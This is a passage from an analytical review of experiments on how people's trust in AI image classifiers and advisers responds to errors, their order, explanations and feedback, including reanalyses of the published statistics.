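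A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. The largest gain came when the aid led a participant to correct a mistake, and the largest loss came when it led a participant to abandon a right answer. When participants were right both before and after the advice, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7, so it took about three correct recommendations to make up for one error.

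Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more strongly than successes. Failures did change trust by larger amounts, but that needn't reflect any special sensitivity to errors. If someone believes that an aid is right 75% of the time, a success (100%) is 25 points from her estimate and a failure (0%) is 75 points from it. On the Bayesian benchmark, a failure should therefore change her estimate three times as much. The aids were right at least 70% of the time, so ordinary learning would produce a ratio of roughly three.

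The same reasoning makes the wrong-first group's behaviour harder to explain as ordinary learning. After 21 errors in a row, the benchmark estimate of accuracy is about 4%. A correct label is then surprising, so it should raise trust far more than another error would lower it.

If gains and losses were instead fixed amounts, the lopsided change would follow directly. Nineteen gains of 1.2 points add up to 23, while 21 losses of 3.7 add up to 78. Someone who begins at 70 would rise to 93 and then fall to 15 in the correct-first order. In the wrong-first order she would fall to zero and climb back to 23. Both sequences end at low trust, and the wrong-first user ends slightly higher because her trust cannot go below zero. A heavier penalty for errors can thus account for a large fall and a small recovery, but not for lower accuracy estimates in the wrong-first group. (Applying these figures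 to the insect task is a stretch, since Yang and colleagues' participants never used an aid that was wrong more than 30% of the time.)

### Small adjustments or none

Average trust in the wrong-first group rose slightly, which could mean that everyone adjusted a little or that a few people adjusted a lot. Two analyses of a recent experiment show why this difference matters.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. Participants completed ten trials of each task, saw the correct answer every time, and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right on the next trial.

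The researchers compared these beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark fitted to each person. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 60% and would move to 64% or 54% is treating the starting belief as worth nine past observations, and should weigh later answers accordingly. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as their benchmarks predicted.

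Caution of this kind keeps people close to what they believed at the outset, but it doesn't necessarily give extra weight to the first outputs they see. Suppose a user expects the insect classifier to be right 80% of the time and gives that belief the weight of two observations. The Bayesian answer after all 40 labels is 49%. If she always moves half the distance from her starting belief to the Bayesian answer, she ends near 65%, whichever order the labels come in. In the experiment, impressions did outlast the evidence for them in another way, by carrying over between tasks. For each extra 10 points of belief at the end of one task, participants began the next about 3 points higher, although the assistant's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated.

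*The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses the same 7,200 trials and finds that the half-sized average adjustment is misleading. In 67.3% of trials, participants did not change their stated belief at all. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the benchmark, compared with 49% across all trials. Biswas and colleagues warn that the 95% figure doesn't show that people are nearly perfect learners who sometimes pause, because it includes only trials in which the stated belief changed. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove an unchanged belief, since people round their answers or don't bother to report small changes.

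Some participants never changed their beliefs about the assistant's accuracy during their 30 trials, even though those beliefs were about 30 points away from its real accuracy on each task. The other participants reduced their average error from about 31 points to 21.

The written answers of the experienced wrong-first group suggest that it may have been similarly divided. If ten of its 27 members had raised their trust by two points and the other 17 had not changed theirs, the average rise would have been 0.7 points, and a graph of averages would make it look as if everyone had raised their trust slightly. Only some experienced users would then have a lasting first impression. Rounding on a seven-point scale could hide small changes in trust, but not the two-point rise that the benchmark implies.

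Biswas and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change a stated belief when an outcome differed more from it. Participants who expected nothing of the insect classifier and then saw 19 correct labels faced about the largest possible difference. If they recognised those labels as correct, their failure to revise their expectations is more striking than the ordinary inertia in the 2026 data.

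### Was lasting distrust a mistake?

The classifier was wrong on 21 of 40 images, so it is reasonable to distrust it. An entomologist who can name most of the animals herself gains little from its labels, and she would overrule it whether its accuracy was 25% or 47.5%. For her, 2 out of 7 would be a reasonable final trust rating whether she saw the errors or the correct predictions first. The wrong-first group did not need to raise its trust much to reach a reasonable rating, while the correct-first group had to lower its trust a lot.

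Users can also learn from how serious errors are, not just from how many there are. The participant who found the misidentifications "too scandalous" was judging their seriousness. A program that confuses two similar plant bugs may still be useful. But if it misnames an animal any student would recognise, it may not have learned the relevant features at all, and later successes on other animals don't remove that concern.

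This reasoning may even explain the five people whose trust fell while the classifier improved. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) describes a variant of the belief-adjustment model in which the reference point R is a minimum standard, and positive evidence that falls short of it lowers belief. A correct label on an easy picture might fall short of a person's standard in this way. But the paper studied persuasion, and in its experiment weak evidence backfired only among people who expected the source to present its strongest case. The comparison is loose because a classifier doesn't choose which pictures to show.

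The argument that participants' distrust was reasonable works well for the trust ratings but fails for the accuracy estimates, because a person can have good reasons to distrust a classifier and still count its correct labels accurately. Some participants may have inferred their accuracy estimates from their eight trust ratings ("I never trusted it, so it can't have been right very often") without trying to recall the labels. In that case, order would still have affected perceived accuracy, but the repeated questioning would have contributed to the effect, and people who use a classifier without rating it might show less of it.

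Nourani and colleagues say the correct-first group calibrated its trust. The evidence shows that this group's trust responded to errors, which is closer to what Lee and See call resolution. Calibration also requires the level of trust to be right. The correct-first group gave higher accuracy estimates than the wrong-first group for the same 40 labels, so at least one group must have been wrong on average. The fall in the correct-first group's trust doesn't show that the wrong-first group was the one in error.

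Whether a group's trust was calibrated also depends on the standard used. If trust should match the classifier's whole record, both groups should have ended at the same level. If it should match recent performance, the correct-first group was right to lower its trust, and even a very low rating would have been justified, because the classifier had just made 21 errors in a row. The wrong-first group had just seen 19 correct labels in a row, so its continuing distrust was the larger error by that standard.

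## Why do lay users keep trusting a classifier that is often wrong?

An error can lower a user's trust only if the user notices it. A user who accepts the label "Brown argus butterfly" on a photo of a metalmark counts it as correct, so the error may even raise her trust. Nourani and colleagues suggest that this may be why the novices in their study trusted the insect classifier.

### Unnoticed errors look like successes

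Let *a* be the classifier's true accuracy. The user recognises a share *d* of the wrong labels as wrong (her error detection rate) and mistakes a share *f* of the correct labels for wrong ones. If she counts a label as right unless she thinks it is wrong, then

perceived accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

Here *a*(1 − *f*) is the share of labels that are correct and look correct, and (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) is the share that are wrong but look correct. For the insect classifier, *a* was 0.475. If *f* is 0.05, a user with a detection rate of 0.9 would estimate the accuracy at about 50%, while a user with a detection rate of 0.2 would estimate it at about 87%. These values of *d* and *f* are illustrative, since Nourani and colleagues published no detection rates.

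The user who arrives at 87% needn't have any automation bias. She has counted carefully, but four-fifths of the errors looked correct to her.

Rearranging the formula shows what happens when the classifier's performance changes:

perceived accuracy = (1 − *d*) + (*d* − *f*) × *a*

The user sees only a fraction, *d* − *f*, of any change in true accuracy. If a classifier's accuracy improves from 40% to 80%, the user with a detection rate of 0.9 sees it rise from 44% to 78%. The user with a detection rate of 0.2 sees it rise from 86% to 92%, a change she could easily miss.

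The order of correct and wrong labels matters less for the same reason. The table applies the formula to the 40 insect labels, with *f* fixed at 0.05. The last column shows the difference between the correct-first and wrong-first orders in the user's running estimate of accuracy, averaged over the eight points at which participants rated their trust. For an observer who judges every label correctly, that difference is 63 points.

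| Detection rate (*d*) | Correct labels that look right | Wrong labels that look right | Final perceived accuracy | Difference between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 10% | 50% | 53 points |
| 0.2 | 95% | 80% | 87% | 9 points |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

When *d* is near zero, a run of 21 wrong labels looks much like a run of 19 correct ones, so their order hardly matters. This holds even for a user with a strong primacy or recency effect, because the effect of order shrinks in proportion to *d* − *f* whatever weights she gives to early and late labels, provided that both rates stay constant during the session. The lack of a detectable order effect among the novices is therefore not evidence that they are immune to first impressions.

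The formula assumes that users count a label as correct when they can't judge it. A user who knows that she can't judge a label might instead leave it out of her count. Her estimate would depend mostly on what she expected of such programs beforehand.

### Evidence that noticing matters

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured both error detection and trust, though not with a classifier. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short text describing a moral situation, along with an AI system's verdict and reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

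| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Compared with sound reasoning, average trust was 0.15 to 0.2 points lower for every additional 10% of participants who reported an error. This is roughly what one would expect if errors lowered trust mainly among the people who notice them. But a missing step may also be a less serious fault than an invented detail, so the pattern isn't proof. Individuals who reported an error also tended to have lower trust (a correlation of −0.45), but this may be partly because people who disliked the verdict looked harder for faults in the reasoning.

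### Lay users can see errors in everyday pictures

If trust in a classifier depends on users detecting its errors, lay users should distrust a poor one when its errors are easy to see. *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, by Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, provides a good test. Its 74 participants, mostly university students, worked through 160 pictures of everyday subjects such as household objects, food, vehicles and animals. The labels came from AlexNet, a real classifier, and the researchers chose the pictures so that half of the labels were wrong. They also cropped and blurred half of the pictures and mixed these at random with the clear ones.

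For each picture, participants rated the label's accuracy and their trust in the classifier from 0 to 100, then kept the label or replaced it. They could write "No" or "Don't know" to reject a label without knowing the right one.

| Picture and label | Kept the label | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct | 87% | 72 |
| Clear, wrong | 7% | 24 |
| Blurred, correct | 60% | 51 |
| Blurred, wrong | 31% | 36 |

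People with no special training rejected 93% of the wrong labels when the pictures were clear, so being a lay user doesn't in itself lead to over-reliance. Knowledge of insects helps with insect pictures because the labels are hard to check without it, whereas telling a dog from a teapot takes no training.

Rejections can serve as a measure of detection in the formula. On clear pictures, *d* − *f* was 0.80 (0.93 − 0.13), compared with 0.29 (0.69 − 0.40) on blurred ones. The difference in trust between correct and wrong labels was also larger on clear pictures (48 points) than on blurred ones (15 points).

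Blurring the pictures did not increase people's overall trust in the classifier. Average trust was about 48 on clear pictures and 44 on blurred ones, and the formula gives a perceived accuracy of 47% and 46%. On blurred pictures, participants accepted more wrong labels but also rejected more correct ones, so perceived accuracy barely changed. Missing wrong labels inflates perceived accuracy only if users still accept most of the correct ones.

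The insect novices may have overestimated their classifier because they saw too few obvious errors to become suspicious. Ingram and colleagues' participants may have kept seeing such errors on the clear pictures, which gave them reason to doubt the labels they couldn't check. Viewers can also tell that they are missing something when a picture is blurred, but not when they see a sharp photograph of a strange bug with a precise name beside it. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

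Replacing a label is an imperfect measure of detecting an error, since a participant might replace a correct label that seemed too vague. Ingram and colleagues also told participants to rate their trust over the whole session, but a 48-point swing between clear pictures suggests that many were rating the latest label. Finally, the formula treats all detected errors alike, although some lowered trust less than others. When AlexNet called a rowboat a speedboat, most participants replaced the label, but their trust stayed relatively high.

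### Why nobody trusted the bad tweet classifier

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) concluded in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* that people can't be tricked by good explanations into trusting a bad classifier. The insect novices seem to be a counterexample, because they trusted a classifier that had explanations drawn by an expert but was wrong more often than right.

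Papenmeier and colleagues analysed responses from 286 people, who first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive. Participants then saw a classifier's decisions on the same tweets, which were described as "very similar" ones. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group. Some groups saw highlights on the words that had most influenced each decision, some saw highlights on random words, and some saw no highlights. Average trust scores ranged from 2.7 to 3.0 for the best classifier and from 2.2 to 2.6 for the middle one. For the worst, they were 1.9 or 2.0 regardless of highlighting.

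These participants could easily see the errors because they could read the tweets, had just judged the same ones themselves, and saw only tweets on which all the original annotators had agreed. With a detection rate of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.05, a classifier that is right 3% of the time seems to be right 13% of the time. With a detection rate of 0.2, it would seem to be right 80% of the time. The 2019 conclusion and the 2020 result are compatible because good explanations don't make people trust a classifier whose errors are easy to see, but people who can't see the errors may trust it with or without explanations.

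The explanations also differed in kind. Papenmeier and colleagues called an explanation high-fidelity if it was faithful to the program, which they checked by confirming that the program made nearly the same decisions from the highlighted words alone. The maps in the insect experiment couldn't be faithful in that sense because there was no program. Every participant saw the maps, so nobody knows whether they contributed to the novices' trust.

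The tweet experiment offers weak evidence that explanations can make an isolated error more convincing. When the 97%-accurate classifier was wrong and participants had been right, they switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time if they saw the faithful highlights, 17% if they saw random ones and 6% if they saw none. But the classifier was wrong so rarely that each participant had about one chance at most to make this mistake, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

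### Do explanations help novices to catch errors?

An explanation should help novices catch errors if it includes something they can check themselves. A saliency map shows which part of an insect supposedly mattered, but novices lack the knowledge to judge whether that part distinguishes one species from another. Nourani and colleagues also report that their participants tended to consult the explanations when they came across errors, but not necessarily when they thought the classifier was right. Novices who don't suspect an error have little reason to study the map.

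In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that lay users can check more easily. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which of several named features are present, such as a striped chest or a white throat, and then predicts the label from those features. If the program reports no striped chest but the bird in the photograph plainly has one, even someone who has never heard of a Savannah sparrow can see the mistake.

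Two studies tested 705 people in total. Participants in one sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and those in the other sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items without learning the true answers, and the model was wrong on two of them. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's label, some also saw the features, and some could correct the features and watch the label change.

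When the model misjudged an email, participants who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw the features. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and accuracy over all the emails was similar, at 81% and 83%. Across the two studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that the features helped only when the task seemed difficult, the features were easy to identify and participants actively corrected them. The evidence for this last condition is weaker because it excludes people who never touched the controls, and those who did use them may have been more careful to begin with.

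Ingram and colleagues showed participants AlexNet's confidence as a colour, a percentage or a bar chart, and compared these displays with a plain one. None of the three raised trust. Higher trust would not necessarily have been better, since half of the labels were wrong, but the displays also did not help participants tell which labels to accept. Even so, 93% of participants preferred one of them to the plain version.

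Some explanations may make errors harder to notice. Park and colleagues varied the wording of the AI system's reasoning. When the reasoning contained phrases such as "without doubt", people were less likely to report an error, though their trust ratings barely changed.

### When users learn the true answers

Outcome feedback can replace knowledge of the subject. If a user learns the true answer after every label, she knows about every past error, even if she knows little about insects. In the formula, *d* becomes 1 and *f* becomes 0, so perceived accuracy equals true accuracy.

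*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would go on a second date. They made ten predictions alone, then revised them after seeing the predictions of an AI system that was about 79% accurate. Nobody can check such a prediction when it is made. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier research by Lu and Yin, which found that people without feedback often judge a model by how much it agrees with them. Agreement is a poor guide to a model's accuracy when people's own opinions are guesses.

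After revising each prediction, some participants learned what the couple had done. This feedback raised the weight they gave to the AI system's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while explanations had no reliable effect. Yet the feedback improved participants' own predictions only slightly in one experiment and not detectably in the other, partly because their revisions became more extreme. The share that went beyond the AI system's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Ahn and colleagues regard the first as too much trust and the second as too little. Another possible explanation for going beyond the AI system's prediction is that participants had learned that every outcome was either yes or no, and so pushed their predictions towards 0% or 100%.

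Feedback increased reliance in that case because the AI system was fairly good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI is bad, using conversations rather than images. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

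The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, that conversation was about a question they had been very unsure about. In the third, with 420 students, it was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line message stating the answer.

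| Experiment | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, feedback | 95% | 61% |
| 2: conversation, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| 3: one-line answer, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| 3: one-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference (the apparent reversal from 38% to 48% was not significant). The one-line answers, which are the closest to a classifier's label, produced the same pattern with less reliance overall, so the result doesn't depend on the assistant's eloquence. Even with feedback, 61% of the students in the first experiment followed an assistant that had just been wrong all four times.

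Jones and colleagues also found that noticing errors may not be enough to lower trust. In the third experiment, students without feedback resisted many of the false answers in the first four conversations. When the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But resisting false answers did not make them more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. The formula leaves out this step because it counts every error a user notices against the classifier.

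Participants sometimes judged the assistant's accuracy better than their behaviour suggested. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, they rated from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had been wrong. The always-wrong assistant scored 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, although participants followed the two about equally often.

A fourth experiment supports the assumption that users initially give an adviser the benefit of the doubt. When the AI assistant disagreed with participants in the first conversation, before it had a track record, it persuaded them 83% of the time. However, users would probably believe a fluent argument more readily at first than a classifier's bare label.

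### Learning which labels to doubt

A novice who knew exactly how accurate the insect classifier was would still not know which of its labels to reject. To catch errors, she needs a clue that distinguishes them from correct labels, and feedback can teach her to use one.

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), that clue was the AI system's confidence. The 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the system's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so looking harder at the animation didn't help. The system's answers counted as correct half of the time.

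Participants saw one of four versions of the system. In the standard version, confidence above 50% usually meant the answer was right. This threshold was 75% in an overconfident version and 25% in an underconfident one. In a reversed version, high confidence usually meant the answer was wrong.

| Version | Judgements correct, first 10 trials | Judgements correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
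| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident version of the system, participants recognised 38% of its errors in the first ten trials and 81% in the last ten, although they had learned nothing about dots.

The reversed version was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who used it still got no more than 60% of their judgements right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to the responses and found that people initially assumed higher confidence meant higher accuracy. Those who failed to learn the reversed version ended up ignoring the confidence scores instead of inverting them.

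These were favourable conditions for learning. An ideal observer could have reached 97% accuracy from the confidence scores alone, and real classifiers' scores are probably less informative. Participants also received feedback after every trial, which seldom happens in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI systems about things they don't already know, and may learn the right answer late or never. Someone who uses a phone app to identify a leaf, for example, will probably never find out whether the name was right.

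## Do early errors always cost more trust than late ones?

The novices in the insect experiment may have been indifferent to order only because they couldn't see the errors. If so, lay users who can see a classifier's errors should respond to order as the experienced participants did. In three other experiments with image classifiers, participants could see the errors because they either learned the right answer after every image or looked for faces, which takes no special knowledge. Early errors did not leave people with detectably less trust at the end of any of the three experiments, and in one of them a serious error seems to have reduced trust the most when it came last.

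### A single false alarm

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, along with a simulated classifier's labels. Some participants imagined they were military operators looking for security risks, and others imagined they were moderating social media for teenagers. For each participant, the classifier either labeled every image correctly or made one false alarm, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm came on the first image, the last image or a random one in between. Participants saw the correct label after saying whether they agreed with the classifier's, so they were unlikely to miss the error.

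Before the experiment, 117 other people rated a set of false alarms as severe or not severe, and the researchers used these ratings to choose the severe and mild errors. After the last image, participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Error on first image | Error at random point | Error on last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
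| Severe-error groups | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild-error groups | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Averaged over both kinds of error, trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. That 0.10 gap is smaller than the 0.14 gap in the right-hand column between groups of people who saw no errors and presumably differed only by chance. The 0.10 gap also comes entirely from the severe errors. A mild error made almost no difference to trust, whether it came first or last.

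Freel and colleagues report significant effects of severity, timing and the interaction between them, each with a partial eta squared of 0.04. Partial eta squared is the variation that a factor accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It follows from the F value and its two degrees of freedom:

partial eta squared = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

For severity, F(1,348) = 4.28 gives a partial eta squared of 4.28 / (4.28 + 348) = 0.012, less than a third of the printed figure. The same formula gives 0.056 for timing (F(3,348) = 6.90) and 0.036 for the interaction (F(3,348) = 4.34).

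The timing effect is therefore larger than printed, but part of it reflects whether an error occurred at all, because the analysis counts "never" as one of the four error times. When the researchers left out the no-error groups, the effects of severity (p = 0.043) and timing (p = 0.047) were only just significant, and the interaction between them was not (p = 0.08). Their main conclusion, that severe errors do the most damage when they come late, depends on that interaction.

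Comparisons between individual groups are also inconclusive. All five significant differences involved the military participants who saw a severe error last, whose trust was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than that of military participants who saw a mild error or none. But isolating the effect of timing requires comparing a severe error at the end with a severe error at the start, and that difference was not significant in either setting. With the settings combined, it is 0.26 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. If the groups were about equal in size, this is roughly two standard errors, which is borderline evidence even before correcting for the number of comparisons.

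Freel and colleagues also conclude that late severe errors eroded trust in the military setting but not on social media. Yet social media participants who saw a severe error last scored 0.55 points lower than those in the matching group who saw none. This difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.34). But the correction was strict. It multiplied each p value by 120, the number of possible pairs among the 16 groups, so the uncorrected value would be about 0.003. A direct test found no evidence that the joint effect of timing and severity differed between the settings (F(3,348) = 0.65, p = 0.58). A severe late error therefore probably lowered trust in both settings.

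An error on the last image could lower trust more for several reasons. Participants who saw the error first then watched the classifier get 13 images right before they rated it, and some of them changed their minds. One wrote that it went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Participants who saw the error last had no later predictions to change their minds. The belief-adjustment model also predicts that an error lowers trust more when trust is already high. And some of the questionnaire's items are about risk and caution, so a recent, alarming mistake could lower the score without changing anyone's estimate of how often the classifier is right.

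A single early error is a weak test of first impressions. On the Bayesian benchmark, an observer who has seen one error expects 33% accuracy, but after 13 correct labels she expects 88%. The wrong-first group in the insect experiment saw 21 errors before its first correct label. Freel and colleagues tested when a rare failure reduces trust most, not whether people recover from a long run of failures.

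### Errors that anyone can see

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) used longer sequences with more errors. (Nourani and Ragan also worked on the insect experiment.) In this study, 153 online workers each checked 90 images in which a simulated classifier had tried to put a box around every human face. In every condition, it was wrong on 18 images, either missing a face or boxing something else. Over three rounds of 30 images, some participants saw 9, 6 and then 3 errors, others saw 3, 6 and then 9, and the rest saw 6 in each round.

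The order of the errors had no significant effect on trust at the end of the session, even though participants noticed both the errors and the trend. Everyone in the analysis correctly judged at least 75% of the classifier's errors and at least 75% of its correct outputs. The researchers excluded only 4 of 157 people for falling below either threshold. Those who saw the classifier improve rated its change about 1.9 standard deviations more positively than those who saw it get worse.

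This weakens the idea that order matters to anyone who can spot the errors. Almost everyone can recognise a face, so the lay users in this task in effect knew the subject. But the classifier was at least 70% accurate in every round, so its early and late performance differed only mildly. The trust score was also coarse, because it averaged responses to three statements, one of which (that it is easy to follow what the system does) has little to do with errors. Participants also estimated accuracy only for the round they had just finished, so this experiment has no equivalent of the whole-session estimate that gave the best evidence of primacy in the insect experiment.

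Having to correct the classifier did lower trust. About half of the participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing that the classifier would learn from this. They trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked each output as right or wrong, whichever order they saw. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the effort of correcting errors makes them more memorable.

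The evidence for this has since weakened. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) combined part of the original data with data from new participants, for a total of 107 people. Some corrected boxes, while others only marked outputs as right or wrong. In each group, only some believed that the classifier was learning. Neither the type of feedback nor this belief had a significant effect on trust, although the paper's abstract says that giving feedback lowered it.

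The 2026 paper also complicates research on order, because participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy fell between the first round and the third even though its accuracy stayed at 80% in all three. In two further experiments, a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, also with a constant accuracy of 80%, and the estimates rose. One of these experiments used every possible order of the three batches of passages, so the order of the batches can't explain the rise.

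Impressions can therefore drift during a session while performance stays the same. The drift in the face task was much too small to explain the steep fall in trust among experienced participants in the insect task who saw the correct labels first. But it may explain why people in the 2020 face experiment distinguished an improving classifier from a steady one more sharply (1.4 standard deviations) than a steady one from a declining one (0.5). If a steady classifier already seems to be getting slightly worse, a real decline is less noticeable.

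### Doubtful cases

Pesenti and colleagues suspected that the order of errors matters little when the errors are obvious, so they blurred their photographs heavily. In their first experiment, 359 people had six seconds per image to confirm the classifier's box or drag it to where they thought the face was. Every group saw 40 boxes, 16 of which were wrong. One group saw 12 of the errors in the first half of the session and 4 in the second, another saw 4 and then 12, and a third saw 8 in each half.

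On a scale from 1 to 7, final trust averaged 3.06 when errors came mostly early, 3.11 when they were evenly spread and 3.13 when they came mostly late. The gap between early and late errors is 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.25. That rules out a large effect of order on final trust for lay users, given a difference in error timing of the size tested.

Behaviour did differ slightly between the groups. Agreement was the share of the classifier's box that the participant's final box covered. On images where the face was hard to find and the classifier's box was wrong, agreement was 0.19 in the group with early errors and 0.24 in both other groups. On easy images with wrong boxes, it was between 0.13 and 0.15 in all three groups.

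A participant who put every box exactly on the face would still score 0.125, because half of the wrong boxes overlapped the face by a quarter. On hard images, the group with early errors scored 0.065 above this baseline, and the group with late errors scored 0.115 above it. The absolute difference is tiny, but people who saw most of the errors late followed the classifier's wrong boxes nearly twice as much.

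Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early failures made people less willing to go along with the classifier when they were unsure. Ordinary learning would produce the same result, because agreement was measured over the whole session and the groups saw the wrong boxes at different points in the classifier's record. If errors were spread evenly within each half, the classifier's accuracy up to the moment a wrong box appeared averaged about 43% in the group with early errors, 60% in the group with evenly spread errors and 71% in the group with late errors. Participants who relied on the classifier in proportion to its accuracy so far would accept more wrong boxes in the last two groups, without giving early errors extra weight. A better test would compare the groups on identical images at the end of the session, once all of them had seen the same number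 of errors.

Still, the effect appeared only on images that were hard to judge. A classifier's reputation can affect how people judge its later outputs only if they are unsure whether those outputs are correct. Participants had little reason for doubt when they saw the correct labels, as in Freel and colleagues' experiment, or when the errors were obvious, as in Honeycutt and colleagues'. They had more reason for doubt when the images showed blurred faces or insects that were hard to identify.

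In their second experiment, Pesenti and colleagues tested whether users' first impressions of a classifier last after an update. For 354 new participants, the classifier was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images in a first session. Participants then saw a message announcing an update based on users' corrections, and all went through the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were correct.

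| Accuracy in first session | Agreement, first session | Agreement, second session | Trust after second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.63 | 3.38 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 3.43 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.61 | 3.34 |

The groups behaved very differently in the first session and almost identically in the second. A participant who tracked accuracy across both sessions would have ended with 50%, 60% or 70% correct, depending on the group, so even ordinary learning predicts some difference in trust. Participants seem instead to have started afresh in the second session. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that they did so because an update was announced. This is plausible, but every group received the announcement, so recent performance might have displaced the older record without it.

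### Repeated sessions and robots

When sessions are days apart, people have time to forget a first impression or settle into it. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people search for houses that met a list of requirements, in three sessions two days apart. Participants could consult an adviser program and check its suggestion against the requirements. Within a session, the program was either always right or always wrong. Eight groups of about 25 people covered every possible sequence of sessions with right and wrong advice. Participants rated their trust after each session, and the researchers compared the groups by the average of the three ratings.

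When only one of the three sessions was good, average trust was significantly higher if that session came first than if it came last. When two were good, the order of the sessions made no significant difference. Among people who had a bad session followed by two good ones, trust rose after the second session and again after the third.

Tolmeijer and colleagues take the first of these results as evidence that first impressions matter, but averaging causes the same problem here as in the insect experiment. If the only good session comes first, the adviser's running record is 100%, then 50%, then 33%, which averages 61%. If it comes last, the record is 0%, 0% and 33%, which averages 11%. An unbiased tally would therefore produce the difference they found. But it would also produce a large difference between two good sessions at the start (an average of 89%) and two at the end (39%), where they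 found no significant difference. Participants probably gave the latest session a lot of weight, though a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small.

Their behaviour also suggests that an adviser can overcome a bad start. After two sessions of bad advice, 63% of one group still opened the adviser's suggestions in the third, when the advice was good, and about 70% of those who did submitted the suggested house. In the group whose adviser had given good advice from the beginning, about 71% opened the suggestions in the third session, and about 87% of those submitted the suggested house.

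*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) found that the same success raised trust in a robot more when it came earlier, but the robot never failed. It cleared three bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table while participants, 201 online and 20 in a laboratory, could step in whenever they didn't trust it with an object. The effect was clearest for the can and the glass in the laboratory. The researchers call this a primacy effect, but ordinary learning also predicts it. On the Bayesian benchmark, a first success raises the estimate of reliability from 50% to 67%, while a fifth in a row raises it only from 83% to 86%.

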